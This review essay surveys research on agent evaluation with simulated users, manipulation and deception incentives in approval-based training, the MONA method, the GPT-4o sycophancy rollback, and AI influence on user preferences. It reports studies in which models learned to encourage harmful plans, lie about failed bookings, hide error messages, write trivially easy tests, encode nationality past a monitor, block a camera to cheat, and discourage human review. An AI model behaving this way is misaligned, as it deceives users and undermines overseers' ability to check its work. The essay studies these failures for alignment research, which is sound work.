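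The averages don't show the large differences between kinds of preference. In shopping, the models scored 0.7 to 0.84 out of 1 on fixed preferences that the user hadn't mentioned, but only 0.09 to 0.30 on preferences that the agent had to prompt the user to form. The agent couldn't have learned these by asking directly, because they didn't exist yet. In the median shopping run, DeepSeek V3.2 bought something without messaging the user. Instructions to consider its uncertainty before each action made it communicate more, but didn't reliably improve its results. With the same instructions, Llama 3.1 70B asked so many questions that it completed only 22.5% of travel tasks, down from 95.7%.

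An average score can also hide a rare disaster. In *Admissibility Alignment*, Duffey (2026) argues that an evaluation is incomplete unless it simulates the whole range of outcomes an agent might cause, including the worst. The paper is mostly conceptual, but a simple calculation supports its argument. If an agent earns 1 for each correct edit and −10 for corrupting a customer's records, one corruption in every 1,000 runs lowers its average reward by only 0.011. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 runs without an incident. Few testers could find enough people for that many runs, so they need simulated users.

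### Do simulated users behave like real ones?

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replaced the simulated customer in τ-bench's 165 tasks with 451 people and compared the results with those of 31 simulators. The agent, GPT-5.2 in every run, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

Like the simulated users in training, these customers were too cooperative and gave complete information early. Of GPT-4o's messages, 1% were short and 49% were polite, compared with 29% and 15% of people's. More capable models were not consistently more realistic. In a small trial, when the researchers described these differences in the simulator's prompt, its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

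The database check is also flawed. People judged that the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark scored as failures, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those it scored as successes. Some of this disagreement must come from errors in the benchmark, since a customer may accept a solution that its designers didn't anticipate. But both measures are needed, because customers can't see the database and may be satisfied by an agent that only claims to have issued a refund.

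Simulated users distort an agent's scores unevenly. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared them with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's shopping tasks. Changing the model that played the user moved an agent's success rate by up to 9 points. Simulated users made agents look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on hard ones. They were the worst substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so a company that relied on them could overlook how its agent treats some customers.

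If a simulator's errors affected every agent equally, the agents' ranking would not change, but Suh and colleagues found with the assistants they trained that a simulator can hide a difference between two agents. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check the ranking. However, the participants in their own study were role-playing, and someone pretending to need a refund may be more patient than someone who needs one.

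Benchmarks can also fail for more ordinary reasons, such as leaked test examples. In December 2025, Princeton researchers removed one agent's results from their *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard because the agent's prompt contained examples from the test. They now use a cleaned set of tasks, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, for their main results. Leaks can spoil tests of single replies as well, but a conversation test has more parts to check, including the user's instructions, the tools and the expected final state.

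### The case for testing single replies

A test of single replies needs no simulated user, so a simulator's faults can't affect the results. Every system also gets the same prompts, which is impossible in a conversation because an agent's question changes what the user says next. Developers can rerun the prompts after each change to a model and use one set of human verdicts to check any number of reward models.

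Results are also steadier when the agent receives complete instructions at the start. When Laban and Hayashi minimised the randomness in text generation, the gap between good and bad runs on complete instructions was 3 points for GPT-4o and 7 for GPT-4o mini. In conversations, the gap remained around 30 points or more, even when they also minimised the simulated user's randomness, because small early differences led to different conversations. A tester therefore needs many more conversations to detect the same improvement, and each one takes several calls to the agent and the simulator. Laban and Hayashi ran over 200,000 simulated conversations for about 5,000 dollars, but conversations with people cost far more.

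Tests on fixed text can also locate a fault when a whole conversation shows only that one exists. Dai and colleagues gave every model the same finished transcripts and asked for one answer, and found that the models' weakness lay in their questions. A developer could test the export agent the same way, using a stored conversation in which the user has already said that the team changed formats. If the agent still repairs the function, it has failed, and the developer can find this out without simulating a user. If it updates the test instead, the developer knows that it can use the answer, but not whether it would have asked the question.

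## Does planning ahead give an agent reason to manipulate people?

An agent that plans ahead will accept a small loss now for a larger gain later, which is why it asks clarifying questions. But if its reward is a person's approval, it can also gain by changing that person, so some researchers want agents to have short horizons.

Suppose the coding agent's reward at each of two turns is the developer's approval, on a scale from 0 to 1, and its edits are right 60% of the time. At the first turn, it can summarise its edit and point out what to check, which earns 0.8, or tell the developer not to bother reading its edits, which earns 0.7 because the developer finds this slightly odd. At the second turn, a developer who still reads the edits catches every wrong one and has it fixed, so they approve 60% of edits, while a developer who has stopped reading approves all of them.

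| What the agent maximises | Honest summary | Discouraging checks |
|---|---|---|
| Approval at the first turn | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Approval over both turns | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Chance that the second edit ends up right | 1.0 | 0.6 |

A myopic agent gives the honest summary, while an agent that counts the rewards from both turns discourages checks. If the agent discounts the later reward, it still discourages checks whenever the discount factor $\gamma$ is above 0.25. The training algorithm treats this the same way as asking a clarifying question, because both lower the immediate reward and raise the later one by changing what the developer does next.

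Developers can penalise the forms of manipulation they have thought of, but a short horizon can also discourage ones they haven't. An agent with $\gamma=0$ has no reason to learn any trick that increases only its later rewards.

### Incentives that training can reveal

However, setting $\gamma=0$ may not be enough to make an agent myopic. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, study learners that can change their own future inputs, such as a news recommender whose choices alter what its readers like. They call a learner's incentive to change its inputs "hidden" if the learner behaves as though the incentive didn't exist, and look for changes in training that would reveal it.

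In the simplest test, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point now and raises it by one point at the next step. Always defecting earns −0.5 per step, and always cooperating earns 0. An agent with $\gamma=0$ should defect, because it values only the current step's reward. Cooperation is therefore a bad sign in this test, because it means the agent has learned to sacrifice reward now to influence its own future.

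Ordinary learners with $\gamma=0$ passed the test. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the learners often learned to cooperate, even though each still had $\gamma=0$. Those that had cooperated earlier were scoring better by the time of the comparison, so they were more likely to be copied.

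Even without selection, a standard algorithm called Q-learning with $\gamma=0$ cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. An agent that is cooperating now probably also cooperated a step ago, and that earlier cooperation tends to raise its present reward. The algorithm can wrongly credit the present action for the increase.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing an article increased a reader's interest in its topic, and readers who disliked what they saw used the service less. Population-based training made the recommender's predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed the readers faster. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of reader was left. The faster change in readers appeared only when accuracy was above 60%, so a test on a weak model could miss it. The researchers built the recommender's influence on readers into the simulation,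 so the result doesn't show how strongly real recommenders affect people.

They tried to remove the incentive by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that any later benefit from its actions would go to another learner. This worked in the simple tests but not in the recommender.

These results also matter for one-shot training. Suppose a company trains several assistants on single replies and keeps the one whose users are most likely to return a month later. The company's selection introduces a month-long horizon, even though each assistant was trained with a horizon of one reply.

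### Training on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a language model learns when its reward is the user's approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and had language models play the users and give each conversation a thumbs up or down. In each round, they trained the model towards conversations rated thumbs up and away from those rated thumbs down, then collected new ones.

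| Situation | Turns | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-style chat wants to do something harmful | 1 | To encourage it |
| A booking fails, but the user can't see the error | 2 | To claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| A user wonders whether to try something harmful | 2 | To leave out the drawbacks |
| A user asks about politics | 1 | To agree, even with extreme views |

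Harmful behaviour appeared in all four situations within a few rounds. The original model had behaved well in most of them, although it already tended to agree with users about politics. Versions of Gemma 2 with up to 27 billion parameters also became much more harmful.

At first, every simulated user rewarded the bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for the therapy chats, so the researchers repeated the therapy test with only 2% of users who would reward it. The model learned to recognise those users from the background information in the prompt, and it encouraged their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A tester who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none of these users. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the trained model and the original.

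Adding ordinary safety data had little effect on the therapy chats, even when it made up 75% of the training data. But it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so it could make a harmful model look safer. Using another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked better, but inconsistently. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned to discourage users from booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

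This study is stronger evidence against using approval as a reward than against long horizons. No conversation in the main experiments lasted more than two turns. In the advice task, which is closest to the two-turn example above, users who took the harmful action enjoyed it and then rated the model more highly. Williams and colleagues call that set-up unrealistic. They found no significant increase in harm with horizons of up to ten steps. They attribute the result to unstable training and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective, but they haven't shown this.

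### One-shot training can reward deception too

An agent doesn't need to change anyone to exploit their approval. It can also make its work look better than it is. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse preference training when raters see only part of what happened. (This is a different team from the one that compared whole conversations.)

Their main example is an agent that installs software and can hide its error messages. Suppose the installation works half the time, with these values.

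| What happened | What the rater sees | True value | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation worked | A success message | 2 | 2 |
| It failed and the agent showed the error | An error message | −1 | −1 |
| It failed and the agent hid the error | Nothing | −1.5 | −0.3 |

A hidden failure is worse than a visible one because someone has to find the cause. A rater who sees nothing gives a hidden failure only −0.3 because they think there is a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure and an 80% chance that it skipped the installation, which is worth 0. On average, showing errors is worth 0.5 and hiding them is worth 0.25. The rater also values showing errors at 0.5 but values hiding them at 0.85, so training teaches the agent to hide them. The agent would stop learning to hide errors only if raters who saw nothing thought the probability of a hidden failure was more than two thirds.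 Lang and colleagues calculated where the agent's behaviour should switch in their own version of this example, and trained agents switched at exactly that point.

They also prove a general result. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true expected return of a policy and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ its expected return as raters judge it. The difference between them is

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)-J(\pi)=\bar E^{+}(\pi)-\bar E^{-}(\pi),$$

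where $\bar E^{+}$ is the average amount by which raters overestimate what happened and $\bar E^{-}$ the average amount by which they underestimate it. Suppose training picks a policy that looks better to raters than the best policy but is truly worse. The left side must then be larger than it is for the best policy, so raters must overestimate the chosen policy more or underestimate it less. The researchers call the first case deceptive inflation. They call the second overjustification, because the agent gives up real value to make a good impression. For example, if raters suspect that silence means the agent skipped a step, it may produce long logs that nobody wants.

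The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to raters. It doesn't require the agent to take many steps, and the problem also affects DPO. The raters never change. The agent doesn't need to plan around their future opinions because hiding the error is already the action with the highest score.

Developers can partly correct for this if they know what raters believe when they see nothing. In four small tests with simulated raters, taking those beliefs into account produced the best policy three times, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of these to luck. But some information can't be recovered. If a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors, no number of comparisons will show how much people mind the suppression.

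### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Approval can mislead developers, as happened in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April and began to reverse it three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The model did well on the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought it felt "slightly off", but none of the tests required for launch measured flattery, and OpenAI released the model because of the users' response. This was an early assessment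 that doesn't break down how much each change contributed.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. One remedy it proposed was to give long-term satisfaction much more weight, which is the opposite of what the argument for short horizons recommends. Someone who quits their job on a chatbot's advice may be delighted that day and regret it a month later, so a later rating can expose bad advice. But in the two-turn example, the agent gained later approval by discouraging checks, so long-term satisfaction is a better measure only if the assistant can't change how people judge it.

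### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to keep the safety of a short horizon without making the agent's behaviour short-sighted. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The agent chooses

$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_a\big[r^{I}(s,a)+r^{A}(s,a)\big],$$

where $r^{I}$ is the immediate reward and $r^{A}$ is an overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later. Rewards from later steps never count towards earlier actions.

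The overseer can therefore separate two actions that ordinary reinforcement learning does not distinguish. If they expect a clarifying question to improve the edit, they give it a high score. They have no reason to approve of telling the developer not to check, and the approval this would win at the second turn doesn't count. As with the far-sighted raters discussed earlier, the score stands in for an action value, but here it must be a prediction that does not depend on what the action actually led to.

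Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA against reward hacking that needs at least two steps. In their first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but very easy tests. Its measured reward rose, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA received less measured reward but wrote better code.

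In the second experiment, the model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decided on them using only the rewritten text. In the constructed dataset, nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the nationality in the tone of its rewrite, where the monitor didn't detect it. The model described a Welsh applicant as having "a very low debt-to-income ratio" and an English applicant with identical finances as having "very little disposable income". The model trained with MONA scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality didn't affect its performance.

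In the third experiment, set in a grid world, the agent is meant to push one box into a hole, but it can block a camera with one box and then score by pushing in two. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the original project's reference results. With ordinary training, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time. With MONA, it never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

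These results depend on how the overseer makes its forecast. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on real outcomes, by having a fixed copy of the model finish each case and scoring its decision, the hidden nationality signals returned. They therefore argue against using hindsight feedback with future systems far more capable than people. Even a forecast can leak information about outcomes. If the overseer consulted a prediction market, traders might spot the hidden nationality, expect a high score and bid up the summary, and the overseer would then approve it without knowing why.

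The overseer in the grid world was also unrealistically good, because its forecasts came from a policy already known to behave well. Heath replaced this overseer with learned models of approval. The best version showed no cheating, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so more training might have made it competent or brought the cheating back.

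MONA also limits what an agent can discover. In 2016, AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go, partly through a move that experts first took for a blunder. An overseer would have expected little from that move, so a MONA agent would be unlikely to learn it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for the AI systems of early 2025, which they thought developers could still monitor and correct. They suggest it for much more capable systems, or where even rare disguised failures would be unacceptable.

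MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step. The agent still has an incentive to impress the overseer with its current action, so MONA wouldn't have fixed the flattery in GPT-4o or the hidden error messages. Developers can make steps small enough to judge reliably, but even a single command can do a lot of damage.

### Rewarding the true goal

Supporters of assistance games would change the reward and keep the long horizon. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that an assistance game removes the incentive to deceive, because the assistant's reward depends on what the human wants rather than on their feedback. The last row of the first table supports this, because an agent whose reward depends on the second edit being right has good reason to keep the developer checking.

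*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* gives an example that reverses the hidden-error problem, because the best assistant reveals its errors. An assistant installs software on a machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The human can then run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the human doesn't run it and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on first, the human runs the experiment only when the installation has worked, which is worth 0.5 on average.

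During training, though, a judge has to score the result. Laidlaw and colleagues propose using a language model as the judge, and claim only that there would be "less incentive" to deceive. Suppose the coding agent can use its last turn to check its edit, raising the chance that it is right from 60% to 70%, or to write a confident report that makes the judge accept a fraction $m$ of wrong edits. Checking scores 0.7 and the report scores $0.6+0.4m$, so the report scores higher whenever $m$ is above 0.25. A judge that sees only the conversation has the same problem as the raters who couldn't see the errors.

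The assistant's model of the human can also be wrong. The robot in the assistive bandit did well because it could interpret the person's choices correctly. Hadfield-Menell shows that if it misinterprets them, it can perform arbitrarily badly.

Even a correct model can give the assistant a reason to withhold information. In another example from *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, a person must choose between two settings for a command. The wrong one is worth 0, and the right one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A short summary shows only which setting is better, while the full manual also gives its value. If the person is noisily rational with $\beta=1$, they choose correctly 98% of the time with the summary, for an average value of 3.93. With the manual, they choose correctly only 73% of the time when the right setting is worth 1, and the average falls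 to 3.86. The assistant therefore shows them the summary. If the real user would have read the manual without trouble, the assistant has withheld it for no benefit.

The same paper describes an assistant that misleads a user in order to learn what they want. The user is choosing between two computers, both designed for ordinary processing. Later, the assistant will choose for the user between an ordinary machine and one with graphics processors, and it doesn't know which kind they prefer. It can make one of the two computers look like a graphics machine and watch which one the user picks. If the user picks whichever looks better, this deception is the assistant's best policy, even though it wants exactly what the user wants. The assistant has a reason to deceive the user because the information is valuable for its later choice, which is also why the coding agent discussed earlier had a reason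 to ask a question.

As with the off switch, the incentive disappears if the two sides can freely tell each other everything they know, but real users and assistants may not understand each other.

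## What if preferences change during the interaction?

In their standard forms, both framings assume that the user's preferences stay fixed while the system is learning them. Carroll and colleagues give an example where this fails. Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. The assistant has learned both her earlier and current preferences, but they don't settle which request it should follow.

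A change in preferences is harder to handle if the assistant caused it. An assistant trained to maximise Alice's future satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. She would end up truly satisfied with an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

### Which preferences count?

Carroll and colleagues define a dynamic-reward MDP as a tuple $\langle S,\Theta,A,T,\{R_\theta\}\rangle$. $S$ and $A$ are the states and actions, as before. Each $\theta$ in $\Theta$ is a "cognitive state" of the person, which includes anything that affects how they evaluate an action. Under the transition function $T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$, the AI's actions can change both the world and $\theta$, which stays fixed in an assistance game. They assume that everyone knows the possible reward functions $R_\theta$ and how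 they change, so that missing information can't explain the remaining difficulty.

That difficulty is that different values of $\theta$ can give the same action different scores. If no policy is best under every reward function that the person could come to have, someone must decide which ones count. The simplest options are to score each step by the person's initial preferences, by those they have at the time, or by those they end up with:

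$$U_{\text{initial}}=\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t),\qquad U_{\text{current}}=\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t),\qquad U_{\text{final}}=\sum_t R_{\theta_H}(s_t,a_t).$$

In one of the paper's examples, an AI can make Bob believe conspiracy theories by showing them to him, and he stops believing when the AI stops showing them. Before he becomes a believer, Bob scores each step with conspiracy theories at −100 and each step without them at 10. While he is a believer, he scores each step with them at 100 and each step without them at −100.

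Another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, concerns a man, Derek, whose great ambition is to be a poet. If his assistant encourages him, he becomes one and hates it. If the encouragement stops, he gives up poetry and his ambition returns. Suppose that ambitious Derek scores each month as a poet at 10, unhappy Derek scores it at −10, and both score other months at 0. Suppose also that encouragement takes effect the following month. The table gives the total scores over three steps.

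| Plan | Initial preferences | Current preferences | Final preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never show Bob conspiracy theories | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Always show them | −300 | 100 | 300 |
| Never encourage Derek | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Encourage him every month | 20 | −20 | −20 |
| Encourage him for two months, then stop | 20 | −20 | 20 |

In Derek's case, the three objectives lead to different behaviour. Under his initial preferences, the assistant has no reason to stop encouraging him, however miserable he is. Under his current preferences, it should never start. Under his final preferences, it should make him a poet and then stop just before the end, so that his ambition returns and he looks back on the misery with approval.

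Existing training methods resemble these objectives. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time use current preferences, because each click reflects what the person likes at that moment. Learning a reward model and then optimising against it over long conversations resembles using initial preferences. Standard RLHF resembles using final preferences, because raters judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them. Carroll and colleagues also class standard RLHF as myopic.

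We might instead use the preferences that people would endorse if they knew more and thought more clearly. But nobody can observe these preferences, so someone has to choose them on the person's behalf. Even a good choice can make that person unhappy. For example, if Derek would endorse his ambition, the assistant should still keep him writing.

Carroll and colleagues also consider scoring each step by the preferences the person would have had without the AI. This avoids freezing the initial preferences, but Derek would have stayed ambitious without the AI, so the assistant again makes him a poet. A stricter objective allows only policies that let the person's preferences develop exactly as they would have without the AI. In most of the paper's examples, the AI then does nothing.

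Their own proposal, ParetoUD, allows influence that is unambiguously desirable. A policy must do at least as well as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have, and no other policy that meets this condition may do better under one of these functions without doing worse under another. This rules out showing Bob even one conspiracy theory, because that would lower the total reward under his original preferences from 30 to −80. But it also rules out anything else that even one possible version of the person would object to.

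One more example suggests that no formula can solve the problem. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She hates being nudged when she is tired, but once she has exercised, she is glad she was nudged and wants more nudges. Her numbers are the same as Bob's. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but an objective that uses only the numbers must treat them alike.

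Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers can either restrict an AI to help that is good by every standard, and risk that it does very little, or decide which kinds of influence are acceptable, and risk being wrong. Designers can't always avoid influence altogether, because a tutor or a therapy chatbot is largely meant to change people. The paper's examples are tiny and invented, so they can show that an objective can fail but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

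### Norms in place of preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject preference satisfaction as the target of alignment. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and can't always weigh one value against another. They therefore consider learning a reward function suitable only for narrow tasks in which people are willing to measure everything on one scale. They say a general-purpose assistant should instead meet the standards of its role, much as we expect of a good human assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards.

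This approach can separate Diana's case from Bob's because the role provides information that was missing from the numbers. People use a personal trainer because they want someone to push them, but they don't use a news feed to be converted.

Role norms are less helpful with the failing export test. The role of a coding assistant might require the agent to report its errors and to check before it deletes anything, but the agent still has to learn from the developer which date format this team wants. Role norms therefore seem more useful as limits on how an assistant serves people's preferences than as a replacement for those preferences. People will also disagree about the norms, such as how hard a trainer should push. Tan and colleagues present their paper as a research agenda, not as a decisive argument.

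Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, makes a related objection to assistance games. The assistant can be unsure which utility function the human has, but it must assume there is one. Spizzirri follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure.

Suppose a developer can't say whether a readable version of some code is better than a fast one. If they thought the two were equally good, they would prefer the fast version once it was made slightly faster. If they still can't choose even then, giving each version a single score can't represent their view. An assistance-game agent can't represent it either, because every reward function in its prior ranks the two versions or ties them. If the developer happens to pick the readable one a few times, the agent will infer that they care more about readability.

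Spizzirri is right about the mathematics, but the agent still has to deliver one version. Spizzirri also argues that a system that keeps several objectives separate must eventually choose by applying a hidden weighting, following an arbitrary rule or asking a person, and dismisses the last option because people can't judge every decision. But a coding agent might need to ask only at the few points where the developer's values conflict, which seems manageable.

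Spizzirri sees the danger in "closure", the point at which a specification stops being revised by the process it governs. On this view, regular retraining only replaces one fixed target with a newer one. Spizzirri instead proposes a system whose values, and the concepts it uses to describe them, keep developing through interaction, but leaves the design to later work and says it is an open question whether anyone can build such a system.

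### Judging the whole course of the interaction

Chen and colleagues keep a reward but apply it to the joint work of human and AI. The reward at each step, $r^*(x_t,a^H_t,a^{AI}_t;\tau_{<t})$, depends on the situation $x_t$, on what both of them do, and on everything that has happened so far. They call the collaboration complementary when the pair does better than either would alone:

$$r^*(x_t,a^H_t,a^{AI}_t;\tau_{<t})>\max\big(r^*(x_t,a^H_t,\varnothing;\tau_{<t}),\;r^*(x_t,\varnothing,a^{AI}_t;\tau_{<t})\big).$$

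Suppose the coding agent's edits are right 80% of the time, the developer working alone is right 70% of the time, and a developer who reads the agent's edits catches half of its errors. Together they are right 90% of the time. If the developer stops reading the edits, they are right only 80% of the time, which is no better than the agent alone. This test would therefore detect the harm done by the previous section's agent, which discouraged checks, even though its approval ratings rose.

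But the formula takes $r^*$ as given. If the developer's standards change during the interaction, someone still has to choose which standards $r^*$ uses. Chen and colleagues don't offer a way to make that choice. The barrier participants at their workshop named most often was a lack of theory about how people and AI interact.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) goes further and treats preference formation as something to control. Its model tracks the world, the person's beliefs, and several layers of preference, from momentary wants to lasting values. It also separates what the AI does from how designers present it, because an interface can influence people too. The system maximises an estimate of the person's well-being, subject to five constraints. Applying these constraints to Bob's conversion shows how much each contributes.

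| Constraint | What it requires | Would it stop the AI converting Bob? |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Little conflict between the layers of preference | Not if the conversion is complete |
| Reflective endorsement | The person, looking back at the end, doesn't regret what happened | No, because the converted Bob approves |
| Bounded influence | Preferences stay close to where they would otherwise have been | Yes, if the limit is tight enough |
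| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that shape preferences don't grow | Yes, if the theories are false |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The system keeps the person's options open when it is unsure what they want | Perhaps, depending on how sure it is |

Bounded influence would also stop the AI from nudging Diana if the baseline is having no trainer at all. Kanwal and Tran allow other baselines and suggest that an educational system might be compared with a human tutor. If Diana's AI is compared with a human trainer, its nudges may be allowed. Whether they are allowed then depends on the baseline, as it depends on the role in Tan and colleagues' proposal, and someone has to choose the baseline too.

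The mathematics also needs work. Kanwal and Tran write $\Delta_t$ for the distance between the person's expected preferences with the system and under the baseline, and require

$$\sum_t\Delta_t\le B\qquad\text{and}\qquad\Delta_t\le\delta_{\max}\ \text{for all } t.$$

$\delta_{\max}$ is meant to limit how fast preferences change, but as written it limits how far they have moved from their starting point. If $\delta_{\max}$ is 0.5, a sudden jump of 0.5 is allowed, while a slow drift of 0.1 per step exceeds the limit at the sixth step.

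Kanwal and Tran criticise ParetoUD because inaction always satisfies it, so following it would often mean doing nothing. Their framework avoids this by leaving more to the designer, who must choose the layers, the measure of distance, the baseline and all the limits. They acknowledge this and describe these choices as research questions. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention is wrong where a person's existing preferences result from something like addiction.

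### How far ahead must a user look?

An apparent change of preference may be a failure to act on a stable one. Someone who wants calm music while working may still listen for an hour to a favourite singer who distracts them. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) examines what it takes for such a person to steer a system that maximises engagement.

In the model, a rational "system 2" decides whether to engage with an item, and an impulsive "system 1" decides for how long. Items are either tempting or useful. Tempting items hold everyone's attention longer, but some users get more value from useful ones. Users first commit to a rule for when to engage. The algorithm then chooses recommendations to maximise total engagement, updating its belief about the user's type as it goes.

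A user who prefers useful items can refuse a tempting one to show this. Write $r_a$ for the value of a tempting item, $r_b$ for that of a useful one, and $\gamma$ for the user's own discount factor. Accepting tempting items forever is worth $r_a/(1-\gamma)$. Refusing once and receiving useful items from then on is worth $\gamma r_b/(1-\gamma)$. Refusing is therefore worthwhile only if $\gamma>r_a/r_b$. Shirali expresses this as a minimum effective horizon:

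$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}>\frac{r_b}{r_b-r_a}.$$

This applies when users who actually prefer the tempting items have enough weight to determine what the algorithm recommends by default. If users who prefer useful items are common enough, their policy of refusing tempting ones changes the default without their having to sacrifice anything.

Shirali also considers a button that users can press to show they aren't interested. Pressing it slightly lowers their payoff, but lets them signal what they want without giving up tempting items completely. In the table's example, a useful item is worth 1, pressing the button subtracts 0.1, and tempting items hold this user's attention for twice as long.

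| Value of a tempting item | Loss per item if the user never steers | Horizon needed without the button | Horizon needed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 20 | 12.5 |

Users have to look furthest ahead when the two kinds of item are almost equally good, which is also when they lose least by giving in. The middle row is more worrying, because a user who looks only three or four items ahead loses a fifth of the possible value every time. One of Shirali's examples is a chatbot that charges for each call and could favour long conversations, which help a student but waste the time of an engineer who wants a quick answer.

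These theoretical results assume that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm has accurate information about how each type of user behaves. They also assume that interests stay fixed within a session, so the model doesn't cover people whose interests the algorithm changes. Those people would presumably find steering harder, because they might stop wanting to steer.

### The case for fixed preferences

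Fixed preferences are much easier to work with. Carroll and colleagues prove that once designers have chosen an objective, a dynamic-reward MDP can be converted into an ordinary MDP, so the standard methods apply. But in the general conversion, the state includes the entire history. If each step of a conversation can go four ways, ten steps give about a million histories. With fixed preferences, an assistant in a standard assistance game needs only the current state and its belief about those preferences. Designers would also have to learn how people's preferences change, and the learning guarantees for assistance games described earlier fail if what the human wants changes in response to earlier rounds.

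A model with fixed preferences can also explain many apparent changes in preference. Chen and colleagues describe a developer who relies on an AI assistant, starts asking for explanations after it makes mistakes, and relaxes again once it proves reliable. This developer may have wanted correct code with little effort all along, and changed only their opinion of the assistant. Carroll and colleagues agree that changes in belief generally shouldn't count as changes in reward, but they doubt that current methods can distinguish the two.

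Another argument for refusing is that the assistant should respect what the user said. Alice asked it to refuse her future requests because she expected to make them, and her instruction achieves nothing if the assistant follows whatever she wants at the moment. But she also made the later request, so the assistant needs a rule for which request takes priority. It could at least remind her of the first request before ordering the food.

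The most serious worry is letting an AI judge which of a person's future selves to serve. An AI that can both change people and choose which version of them to please can nearly always find a version that approves. Converting Bob scores 300 by the preferences he ends up with, but if those preferences don't count, the AI gains nothing by creating them. But relying on initial preferences also has a drawback. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences of a user who currently endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It would keep encouraging those patterns, even if the user would otherwise have come to question them.

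These problems are more serious when the system has more influence. Kanwal and Tran accept that simpler models may be adequate for systems with limited and brief influence, and Spizzirri thinks a closed specification is often adequate for bounded tools that people monitor. An agent that fixes one export test is unlikely to change anyone's taste in date formats, so treating the developer's preference as constant does little harm.

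An assistant that remembers its user for months can influence their choices even if it never tries to persuade them. Long and Chilton (2026), in *SPEAR*, describe a traveller who tells a booking agent that a less convenient airport is fine if it saves at least 100 dollars. The agent saves this as a rule, the traveller keeps accepting its suggestions, and a choice made for one trip becomes the default for every later one. They recommend that users be able to see and edit such rules, and that the agent sometimes ask whether to keep them. The traveller then decides whether the rule stays, but someone who accepts every suggestion out of convenience may confirm the rule for the same reason.
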